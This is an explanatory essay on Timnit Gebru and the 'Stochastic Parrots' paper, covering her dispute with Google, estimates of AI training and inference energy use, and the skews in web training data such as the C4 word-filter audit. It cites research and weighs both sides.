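# Timnit Gebru's critique of large AI systems, and whether ethical criticism of AI can be separated from forecasts of its capability

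## Timnit Gebru, the 2021 paper and the question it raised

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. She founded and directs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and until December 2020 she co-led the ethical AI team at Google. Most people outside her field know her for the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) and for how she lost her job over it. She shared first authorship with Emily M. Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and they wrote it with other colleagues. The paper is about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and its subtitle asks whether they can be too big. These models have improved enormously since then, which raises the question of how much of the criticism depended on what they could do at the time.

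### What a language model is

A language model learns to predict pieces of text from the text around them. Usually it estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. *Stochastic Parrots*, an explainer by Sánchez García and Gasser for the magazine *Science for the People*, uses the English Bible as an example. A simple program counts which words follow which, and finds seventy-five different words after "In the". To write a new text, the program in effect rolls a seventy-five-sided die, weighted so that common continuations come up more often. If the die lands on "beginning", the program looks up what can follow "In the beginning" and rolls again, repeating the process until the text is as long as needed.

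Counting of this kind can use at most about eight words of context, because longer sequences rarely recur. Neural networks avoid this limit by using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of a table of counts. Training changes the parameters little by little until the network's predictions fit the training text. The networks of 2021 could use more than two thousand words of context. With a little extra training, and sometimes none, the same network could translate, summarise or answer questions.

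"Large" refers to the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Bender and colleagues list twelve models from the period, and three of them are enough to show the growth:

| Model | Developer | Year given | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| Switch-C | Google | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

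From BERT to Switch-C, the number of parameters rose about 4,600-fold and the amount of training text about 47-fold. The parameter count somewhat overstates Switch-C's effective size, because the model uses only a small part of its parameters for any one word. Even so, GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT.

### Gebru's route to the paper

Gebru grew up in Ethiopia, the child of Eritrean parents. According to Carnegie Corporation's *Timnit Gebru* (2023), she fled political violence there and sought asylum in the United States at sixteen. Her first interests were circuit design and music, which led her to Apple's audio group. A graduate class on image processing then got her interested in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with pictures. She told the Associated Press (*Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew*, 2022) that for a big part of her life she had not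 connected engineering with wars or labour issues at all. According to Verso's *Timnit Gebru*, she took a PhD at Stanford and worked at Microsoft before Google made her co-lead of its ethics team in 2018.

That same year she and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, published *Gender Shades*. They tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph of their face, and split the results by skin type and sex. According to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, the error rate reached 35% for dark-skinned women, while the software was almost always right about white men. A single accuracy score would have hidden the gap. The finding applied to the products as they were when tested, and a company could answer it by making its product more accurate. In 2022 Gebru also complained to the Associated Press about the use of face recognition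 in surveillance and about the automated systems at the US-Mexico border, and more accurate software would not address those complaints.

With other colleagues, she also wrote *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposes that every dataset come with a document recording its origin and proper uses. In the 2021 paper, she and her co-authors recommend the same practice for language models.

That paper began in private messages between Gebru and Bender about the limits of the technology. Bender suggested turning them into an article. Seven people drafted it in about a month and submitted it in October 2020 to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

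### What the paper argues

*Stochastic Parrots* draws on earlier research (the draft had 128 references) and reports no new experiment. Its argument has five parts. The first is that training takes a great deal of energy and money, and the people most exposed to climate change seldom benefit from English-language models. The second is that the training data over-represents whoever writes most online and has grown too large for anyone to document. The third is that language models, in the authors' view, have access only to the form of language and not its meaning, so high scores on tests of "understanding" draw effort away from better approaches. The fourth is that synthetic text can cause harm. Readers find intention in fluent writing even where there is none, which can lead to abuse, extremist recruitment and mistakes in translation. Here the authors call a language model a "stochastic parrot",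 where "stochastic" means governed by chance. The last part recommends weighing the environmental impact and expense before building a model, collecting no more data than the documentation budget can cover, and consulting the people a system may hurt. The authors do not ask for a ban. They discuss automatic captions for deaf people as a benefit that larger models might bring, and ask how to keep it while limiting the damage.

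### The dispute with Google

Few of those involved expected trouble. According to a *Wired* article quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead on the ethics team, thought the paper worthwhile but likely to bore readers, and an academic who saw it after submission found it "middle of the road". Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, also knew about the paper early, as Gebru had mentioned it in her reply to the glowing annual review he gave her in October.

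In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru in a video meeting that the paper had to be retracted or the Google authors had to take their names off it. *Wired*'s *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) opens with that call. Gebru then wrote two emails. In one, sent to an internal staff list, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference, and urged them to look for ways to put pressure on the company from outside. The other went to her managers and remains unpublished. By her account, as DatacenterDynamics reported it, she refused to retract the paper without further discussion and said she would otherwise resign after an appropriate time. Dean described her conditions more specifically, saying she wanted to know whom the managers had consulted about the paper and exactly what those people had said.

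Google answered that it could not meet the conditions, accepted her resignation at once and cut off her email. On the evening of 2 December she announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out.

Gebru and Google agree on most of the events of her departure. She made a conditional offer to leave later, and Google ended her employment immediately. Dean called that a resignation, while Gebru called it a firing and said she had only asked to settle "a last date" after her holiday. Later summaries tend to say that Google fired her for writing the paper, as Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) does. But at the time, Gebru said she was fired over her email to the staff list, although Fortune (2020) reported that both sides traced the break to the request to withdraw the paper.

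Dean also gave staff a scholarly reason, writing that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He said it described the environmental impact of large models without the later work that made them more efficient, and their biases without the recent work on reducing them. He added that Google had received the draft only a day before the authors submitted it. The best evidence on whether the paper ignored relevant research is MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), because the magazine had obtained the draft from Bender. It found that the authors referred to several efforts to shrink models and measure bias, but argued that these had not been enough. Bender said that she was open to adding references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and "never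 for the quality of the literature review".

Dean's charge looks overstated, at least on efficiency. The published version names several techniques for making models smaller and cites research on energy-saving AI, though it may still give that research too little weight. His objection also matters beyond the personnel dispute. If costs and biases were already falling, then part of the paper's criticism applied to a temporary stage of the technology, and its strength depended on how fast the technology would improve.

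More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest within days. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's departure, according to Sánchez García and Gasser, and it appeared in March 2021 under four names. According to the acknowledgments, it had seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names at their employer's demand. One of the four names is "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had also dismissed by then, two months after Gebru. The company said that Mitchell had violated its code of conduct and security policies. Sánchez García and Gasser, who side with the authors, treat both departures as retaliation for the paper.

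The quarrel made the paper famous. Gebru told the Associated Press in 2022, "I don't think the paper would have made waves if they didn't fire me." Its fame is therefore weak evidence for or against its arguments.

### After Google

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021. It is "distributed" because its researchers live in many places, ideally among the people they study. One of its first projects used satellite images to trace the spatial legacy of apartheid in South Africa. Raesetje Sefala, the research fellow working on it, had grown up in a township. Gebru wanted the institute to be able to conclude that a given system should not exist. She also called for regulation requiring technology companies, like drug companies, to show that a product does no harm before they sell it.

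She remains critical of the field. In a June 2026 interview with Satyanarayana for *Scientific American*, *Timnit Gebru* (2026), she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and listed poor documentation and testing on training data among its faults. That September she received the Right Livelihood Award, a Stockholm prize that the press often calls the alternative Nobel. In its *2026 Announcement* (2026), Right Livelihood honoured her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for building technology rooted in justice and lived experience. She was one of four recipients chosen from 200 nominations, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026).

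Simon & Schuster will publish Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, on 16 February 2027, and Verso will publish the British edition two weeks later. Until the book appears, her papers, talks and interviews are the evidence for what she thinks.

### Two communities and one question

Gebru belongs to the research community usually called AI ethics. It grew out of work on bias, labour and accountability, and mostly studies systems already in use. Much of it has depended on the companies it examines. Bender told MIT Technology Review that many leading ethics researchers work at large technology firms because the money is there, and she feared that Google's conduct would have "a chilling effect" on them. A second community, AI safety, grew out of work on keeping highly capable systems under human control, including systems nobody has built yet. People do cross between the two. Future of Life Institute's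 *Laying the foundations for ethics and safety in computing and AI* (2024) announced a single prize for pioneers of both, with Batya Friedman and James Moor honoured for computer ethics and Steve Omohundro for AI safety. *Stochastic Parrots* recommends Friedman's method of designing technology around the values of those it affects.

The communities differ most visibly over forecasts. Safety researchers need to predict what AI systems will be able to do, because the dangers that worry them depend on it. Many ethics researchers regard such forecasts as speculation or advertising. Gebru repeated this criticism in October 2026, saying in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that technology leaders market their products as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". But "faulty" and "unreliable" are themselves claims about capability,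 meaning what a system can dependably do on a given task. The 2021 paper also contains a modest forecast, that models would keep growing as long as larger ones performed better.

An ethical criticism of AI is separable from claims about its capability if the criticism's conclusion stays the same across the whole plausible range of present and future capability. The paper's complaint about undocumented training data is a fair example. If a company has included someone's home address in a dataset that nobody has catalogued, that person has no way of finding out, and a more capable model trained on the same data does not help them.

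In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the case, its best-known example of a translation error, to warn that fluent output conceals mistakes. How much caution the warning justifies depends on how often the software is wrong and how easily a reader can tell, and both can change with the next model. The same arrest would also support the complaint that no person or company had to answer for the translation, which doesn't depend on capability. One incident can support both kinds of argument, so whether a criticism can be separated from forecasts of capability depends on the argument being made. A criticism that depends on capability may still be correct about the systems people use today.

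## Energy, money and who pays for larger models

A power station burns the same amount of gas however capable the model it powers turns out to be, so the environmental argument seems to be the part of the 2021 paper that depends least on what AI can do. Bender and colleagues also put it first, writing that for models of the size they were discussing, "the first consideration should be the environmental cost".

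### The argument

Bigger models take more computation to train, and therefore more electricity and money. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation behind the largest deep-learning models grew 300,000-fold in six years. Researchers seldom tried to limit this growth. In a sample of papers from three leading conferences, most claimed better accuracy as their main contribution, and none gave that place to better efficiency.

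The next premise is that climate change reaches poor and marginalised people first, while language technology mostly benefits people who can afford a smart speaker and whose way of speaking the technology can handle. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, or the 800,000 people hit by floods in Sudan should suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models, when nobody is building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They say this "doubly" punishes such communities. Their advice to weigh the costs before building a model rests on these premises. They also want developers to report the energy a model uses and to treat efficiency as a goal alongside accuracy.

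### The 284-tonne figure

This part of the paper compares 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide with the roughly 5 tonnes a year that the average person emits. The 284-tonne figure comes from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They ran several well-known models for up to a day each, sampled the power the chips drew, and scaled the result up to the full training time that the developers had reported. They then added 58% for cooling and other overheads, the average for data centres, and converted the electricity into emissions at the US average rate. They estimated that training a standard translation model called Transformer (big) emitted 192 pounds, or 87 kilograms, of carbon dioxide.

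The 284 tonnes is an estimate for a neural architecture search that Google researchers ran to find a design called the Evolved Transformer. In such a search, a program generates thousands of variants of a network's design, trains them and keeps the best. Strubell and colleagues did not repeat the search. They took the reported number of training steps, 979 million, and estimated the emissions from running them on ordinary graphics chips in an average American data centre. Their estimate for designing a model this way is about 3,300 times their figure for training one. Bender and colleagues blurred this distinction when they wrote that Strubell's team had trained a model with the search and that "the training procedure" emitted 284 tonnes.

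In April 2021, a month after *Stochastic Parrots* appeared, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) put the search's actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the earlier estimate, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search and Jeff Dean, who had criticized Gebru's paper for ignoring efficiency gains.

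Most of the gap came from a misunderstanding. To save time and money, Google had tested the search's candidate designs on a small stand-in task, with a smaller network and an eighth as much text per step. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training throughout, which inflated their estimate by a factor of 18.7. Correcting that alone brings it down to 15.2 tonnes. The remaining factor of about five comes from Google's equipment. Google's own chips did roughly 3.3 times as much work per unit of energy as the graphics chips in the estimate, and its data centre had energy overheads of 10% instead of the assumed 58%.

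Only part of the factor of 88 can fairly be called a mistake. Strubell and colleagues had asked what the search would emit in an average data centre, and the corrected answer to that question is 15.2 tonnes. Google was also correcting an estimate of its own emissions, partly with power measurements that only it could make. But the larger correction uses details from published papers, and Patterson and colleagues admit that the original report on the search had scattered those details over several sections. They also thank Strubell for suggestions.

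The wrong number spread widely. In *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, Patterson (2022) complained that later papers had treated the emissions from the search as the emissions from training the model it found, and so had compared one training run to the lifetime emissions of five cars. By Patterson's account, training the Evolved Transformer on Google's hardware cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent.

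The argument itself survives, because Patterson and colleagues also estimated what some truly large models had cost to train:

| Model | Parameters | Electricity for training | Emissions (CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 232 MWh | 96 tonnes |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,287 MWh | 552 tonnes |
| GShard | 619 billion | 24 MWh | 4.3 tonnes |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion | 179 MWh | 59 tonnes |

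The discredited emissions figure that Bender and colleagues cited was far too high for the architecture search it described. Training GPT-3, the best-known model they were worried about, emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, almost double that figure.

The premise that larger models take more energy and money needs qualifying, because both depend on the amount of computation, and parameter count is a poor guide to that. Switch Transformer (Switch-C) has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about a seventh of the electricity to train, largely because it uses so few of them at a time. This supports Dean's point about efficiency, although the models in the table do different jobs, so comparisons between them are rough.

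The 552 tonnes equal the emissions from about three round trips of a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Training Google's four large models (Meena, GShard, Switch Transformer and T5) took less than 0.005% of the electricity the company used in 2019. The boldest prediction in the dispute over energy and emissions came from the industry's side. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and co-authors predicted that emissions from training would fall if the whole industry adopted efficient models, specialised chips and clean, well-run data centres.

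### From training to everyday use

Training happens once, but people may use a model for years. Patterson and colleagues put the whole footprint into a formula:

footprint = (energy to train + number of queries × energy per query) × emissions per unit of electricity

Bender and colleagues had warned that, in the long run, using a model might cost far more than training it. For years outsiders could only guess at the energy used per query, and their guesses for similar tasks differed by a factor of ten or more. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first detailed measurement from a large company's working system. They found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of energy, less than a television uses in nine seconds. It emitted 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent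 and used 0.26 millilitres of cooling water, about five drops. The energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

The measurement is broader than earlier ones, covering the AI chips, the computers that host them, idle machines kept in reserve, and cooling. It leaves out training, the networks outside the data centre and the user's own device. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few heavy prompts would pull up the average, so their figure describes a typical prompt fairly well but is a bad basis for estimating a total. The carbon figure is also lower because it takes into account the clean energy Google buys. If it were based on the local grids' average emissions for 2024, which the same paper gives, it would be about 0.09 grams per prompt, three times as much.

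Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) has a wider scope. Mistral had consultants and the French agency for ecological transition examine the full life cycle of its Large 2 model, including the manufacture of servers. The study counted grid emissions without giving credit for clean-energy purchases. By January 2025, after 18 months of use, the model had accounted for 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Mistral lists these figures under training, but they also include use. According to TechSpot, training and use together made up 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water. A single reply of 400 tokens, perhaps a page of text, accounted for 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent and 45 millilitres of water.

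That is 38 times Google's carbon figure and more than 170 times its water figure. The gap comes partly from what each company counted and partly from differences in models, hardware and reply length. Mistral calls its study a first approximation because nobody has yet made a reliable inventory of what it takes to manufacture the chips. Even on Mistral's higher figures, one reply has a very small footprint, and the model's total equals that of about 18 billion replies.

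The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the best totals for the industry as a whole. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's demand. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, their consumption grew by 17% that year, while electricity demand in general grew by 3%. Consumption at data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50%.

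Multiplying the small amount of energy a prompt uses by a large number of users does not come close to data centres' total electricity use. At 0.24 Wh each, a billion median Gemini prompts a day would use 0.088 TWh a year, about one part in 5,500 of what data centres used in 2025. The IEA similarly estimates that simple AI queries would need less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every ordinary web search.

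Heavier work accounts for much of the difference. The IEA estimates that generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out a task in many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. If one prompt in a hundred took a thousand times the usual 0.24 Wh, the median would stay the same, but the average would rise to about 2.6 Wh, eleven times as much. Training adds to the total, as does the ordinary computing that data centres did before chatbots. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Running at full power all year, that equipment would use 8.3 TWh, twice the IEA's figure for all the world's web searches.

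Meanwhile, the IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the 50% rise in electricity use by AI-focused data centres in 2025 means they did work equivalent to about fifteen times as many of the previous year's tasks. The main AI companies reported only three times as many users, so most of the growth must have come from each person using AI more, from heavier tasks and from training.

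Efficiency kept pace with demand for most of a decade before falling behind. Patterson and colleagues noted in 2021 that the world's data centres had increased their computing capacity by 550% since 2010 and their energy use by only 6%. The IEA's totals don't strictly refute the forecast that training's carbon footprint would shrink, because they cover every use of a data centre and measure electricity instead of carbon. They do show that more efficient computing has not reduced the industry's electricity consumption, and on this point Bender and colleagues have been more accurate than Google.

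### Who pays

The example of the Maldives is a stronger argument against the industry as a whole than against any single model. Training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about one part in 60 million of a year's global emissions, and nobody could trace a flood to it. But the IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, about 2% of the emissions from electricity generation worldwide. People in low-lying countries will bear a share of that harm whether or not they ever use a chatbot. That is unfair even if the forecast is wrong, though how serious it is depends on how much emissions grow.

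Bender and colleagues argue that buying clean power is not enough, because data centres take green electricity away from other uses. Patterson and colleagues call it a fallacy to treat the supply of clean power as fixed, since Google's long-term contracts pay for wind and solar farms that might not otherwise exist. Recent figures give both views some support. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. But data-centre developers who cannot get a grid connection quickly enough are planning gas-fired plants on site, and the IEA thinks these could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

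Some of the cost now falls much closer to the data centres. Because they are large and built quickly, they can force a region to pay for new power stations and power lines. The IEA finds that this may or may not raise household bills, depending on how regulators divide the expense. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the local ballot measures on them, and bills were among their complaints.

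The financial half of the argument has held up best. Strubell and colleagues used the records of one of their own models to estimate that a single training run would cost $52 to $175 in rented computing. Developing the model took 4,789 runs, which would cost an estimated $103,000 to $350,000. They worried that such sums would shut universities out of research and let the best-funded groups pull further ahead. Patterson and colleagues, who disputed much else, agreed that training costs make this kind of research too expensive for many people. The sums are now much larger. The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026.

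### Small models for particular jobs

In *Frugal AI*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, Gebru (2026) argues that engineers should make a specific tool for a specific purpose, as they do when they design a vehicle, rather than a cheaper ChatGPT. "Why do we need chatbots?" she asks. A developer who knows what should go into a system and what should come out can test whether it works. Her example is Whisper, an OpenAI model that both transcribes and translates speech. She says it has invented whole passages, and once turned a remark about a necklace into a story about a man killing people with a knife. Older speech recognition also made mistakes, she says, but not of that kind.

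Her favourite counterexample is Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which collects recordings to revive the Māori language and builds tools only for that language. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused, saying its work must serve Māori people first. Gebru also works with Lesan, which covers Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP. She proposes that such groups form a federation, share data and offer customers a single point of access. Her institute is buying its computers for a one-time $400,000 because renting the equivalent from a cloud company would cost almost $2 million a year.

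Gebru goes too far when she says industry has "absolutely no incentive" to look at methods that take fewer resources. A company that answers billions of prompts saves money by making each one cheaper, and the 33-fold fall at Google is the kind of result this incentive produces. But companies lack a reason to use less in total, or to help small competitors do without the large companies.

The usual reply to Gebru is that one general model can replace many small ones. Patterson and colleagues made this argument early, noting that GPT-3 can take on new tasks without new training. They also gave an example directly relevant to Dhivehi and Sudanese Arabic, Google's GShard, which translates a hundred languages into English. It beat separate models for each language by an average of 13.5 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. Languages with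 little training data, such as Yoruba, gained the most, so pooling languages can evidently help the smaller ones. But GShard only translates, so it is a single-purpose tool, and translation into English is of limited use to a Yoruba speaker who wants to read an English text.

Whether a general model saves energy depends on numbers that the slogan leaves out. Suppose *n* small models could do its work, and people send *Q* queries in all. The general model uses less energy only if

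*n* × *T*(small) + *Q* × *e*(small) > *T*(large) + *Q* × *e*(large)

where *T* is the energy to train one model and *e* the energy per query. Patterson and colleagues give 2.8 MWh for training a specialised model that helped scientists search the research on COVID-19. At that rate GPT-3 would have to replace about 460 specialised models to break even on training. Then come the queries. Mistral AI found that the impact of producing a given amount of text is roughly proportional to the size of the model, so a model ten times larger costs about ten times as much to run. If the general model costs more per query, heavy use eventually wipes out whatever it saved in training. On energy alone, Gebru has the better case for a common task that a small model does well.

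A general model's advantage is that it can do jobs for which nobody has built a small one. How useful that is depends on how well it does them. But Te Hiku's refusal concerns who controls a people's language, so a better model from an American company would not change it. Gebru reports a related harm from Meta's announcement of a translation model for two hundred languages, 55 of them African. Investors told small language companies to close because Facebook had "solved it". The announcement could do that harm whether or not the model was any good.

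### Cost and worth

Anyone with access to the meters can measure how much energy a model has already used without taking a view on the future of AI. An engineer can estimate the energy for a planned training run from the number of chips, the power they draw and the number of days they will run. Energy use after training is harder to predict because it depends on how popular the model becomes and what people ask it to do.

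Deciding whether AI justifies its energy use and expense also requires a judgement about what it is good for. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (November 2026) summarised Gebru's view as being that AI data centres "aren't really necessary". The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's consumption, if enough firms adopt them. Its examples, such as monitoring power grids and tuning factory processes, look more like the specific tools Gebru favours than like a chatbot, so we can't simply credit large language models with the savings. Bender and colleagues asked developers to weigh environmental harm and financial cost before building, when the benefit is still a prediction. A developer who expects a model to speed up medical research and a critic who expects it to produce unreliable text can agree on how much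 energy it will use and still disagree about whether to build it. Even if the developer is right, someone would still have to show that the benefits reach the people in the Maldives and Sudan who share the environmental harm.

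## Training data, documentation and the people who label it

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the web. GPT-3 drew 60% of its training mix from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as Dodge, Sap and colleagues note in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Bender and colleagues argue that even an archive that size doesn't include everyone, because web text goes through several stages of selection before a model learns from it, and each stage favours people who already dominate public discussion.

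### How web text narrows

Internet users are younger than the world's population and more likely to live in rich countries. Developers then train their models on only some parts of the web. OpenAI trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on pages that Reddit users had linked to. In 2016, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Wikipedia is another standard source, and surveys found that only 8.8% to 15% of its contributors were women or girls.

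The Reddit figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they describe the people who chose the links, not those who wrote the pages. Still, those choices determined GPT-2's training data and influenced GPT-3's too, because OpenAI trained a classifier to keep the Common Crawl pages that most resembled Wikipedia, a collection of books and GPT-2's training data. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. The filter reportedly worked well on unintelligible pages, but Bender and colleagues point out that nobody had measured what else it removed.

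Some people also leave the big platforms or are suspended from them. One ethnographic study documented several cases in which Twitter suspended users who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent them. People who feel unwelcome may write elsewhere, as some older adults do on blogs about age discrimination. But a crawler finds pages by following links, so it is more likely to miss a blog that few sites link to.

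The last stage is filtering. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) was used to train Switch-C, the largest model Bender and colleagues discuss. C4's makers removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most are sexual, and a handful are racial slurs or terms used by white supremacists. The list also includes "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so Bender and colleagues expected the filter to remove text from websites built by and for LGBTQ people.

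"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the population, but its figures do not establish this. They describe who takes part online, which is only a rough guide to what those people think, and the word list used to filter the data must have removed some racist pages too. The paper's narrower claim about the filter was easy to test, and results from a test came out a month later.

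### The audit of C4

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 from the same April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, once with the blocked-word list and once without it, and compared the two. They had a stake in the result, since their team included Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, and William Agnew, whom that paper credits with the point about "twink". But they put the data online for others to check.

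The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages. That was about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. When the team sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample that the team read by hand, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless. The filter therefore made many mistakes, although most of the pages in that sample were the kind it was meant to remove.

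The largest differences were between dialects. The team estimated a page's dialect using software trained on 60 million tweets that had been matched by location to census data on race and ethnicity.

| Variety of English | Share of its pages that the list removed | Share of pages in the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
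| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The blocked-word list removed African American English at almost seven times the rate of white-aligned English. But it cannot be the main reason the dialect is so rare in C4, because restoring every page it removed would raise the dialect's share only to about 0.11%. Most of the narrowing must have happened earlier, through the other filters and differences in who writes web pages, unless software trained on tweets often fails to recognise the dialect in longer and more formal text. The audit therefore supports the account of web text narrowing in stages, but suggests that the list, the account's most vivid example, is one of the smaller causes.

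The data is also skewed geographically. Just over half the pages in a sample were on servers in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many. These numbers overstate the gap, because many sites use servers abroad.

### From the data to the model's judgements

A lopsided dataset does not prove that a model trained on it will treat people unfairly, so Dodge and colleagues looked for a connection. They put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model first trained on C4. Each question named people from two ethnic groups and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver, without giving any information that could settle it. The model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded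 words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

This is a correlation, and the team say they have not shown causation. They also found that the gap varied by source, from 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles to no gap in Al Jazeera articles. A developer could presumably reduce this bias by choosing sources carefully, but reducing many kinds of bias at once would be much harder.

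The questions in that test name the groups, so a developer could train a model to decline them. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, used a method that never mentions race. They adapted it from sociolinguistic studies in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. A language model reads a short text, such as a tweet, in either African American English or standard American English, and makes predictions about its writer. The two texts have the same meaning in one set of trials, so that only the dialect differs, and different meanings in another, as they would in real life. They found that prejudice against the dialect affected the models' decisions about people's character, employability and criminality.

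A word filter doesn't help against this, because the texts need not contain offensive words. Training a model never to make hostile remarks about Black people wouldn't be enough either, since the prejudice appears in decisions that never mention them. It isn't obvious that a more capable model would do better, because if it is better at working out who wrote a text, it has more information on which to discriminate.

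An audit also finds only the biases its designers think to look for. Bender and colleagues note that most audits start from the categories in American discrimination law, which may not be the ones that matter elsewhere. The measuring tools have flaws too. Perspective, a widely used program for scoring how toxic a text is, gave higher scores to sentences that merely named marginalised groups, a flaw much like that of C4's blocked-word list.

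### Value-lock

Training text also reflects the time when it was written. Bender and colleagues use the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models will preserve older, less inclusive ways of describing people after society has changed. In their example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly as the Black Lives Matter movement grew. They also wrote about earlier cases, which made the connections between them visible. A model trained before those edits would have learned from the older, less complete coverage.

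How far a model stays locked into the views in its older training data depends partly on the cost of retraining. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large corporations could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with social change. That now looks too pessimistic, since the leading developers release new models several times a year. Newer models can learn from newer text, although their training data usually still includes the older text. But retraining can't make up for events that the news never covered. News organisations ignore some movements, and they tend to cover protests that turn violent and skip peaceful ones.

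### Documentation debt and the datasheet

To correct any of this, a developer has to know what is in the data. Bender and colleagues call it "documentation debt" when datasets are both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They therefore advise developers to collect only as much data as their budget allows them to document thoroughly. They also recommend choosing what to include rather than scraping everything and then trying to weed out the worst.

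*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows an idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's sheet answers questions about why it was made, what it contains, and how it is collected, cleaned, used, distributed and maintained. The dataset's makers read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they can still change their plans, and write the answers as they go. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the sheet for the makers, because part of its purpose is to make them think about what they are doing.

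As an example, they completed one for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known collection of photographs from 2007. Some of its questions and answers, in shortened form, are:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the dataset for? | Testing whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person |
| How much does it contain? | 13,233 images of 5,749 people |
| Does it identify subgroups? | Not at first; a later study found that 77.5% of the people were male and 83.5% white |
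| Did the people in it consent? | No; the photographs had already appeared in news stories |
| Did anyone carry out an ethical review? | Unknown |

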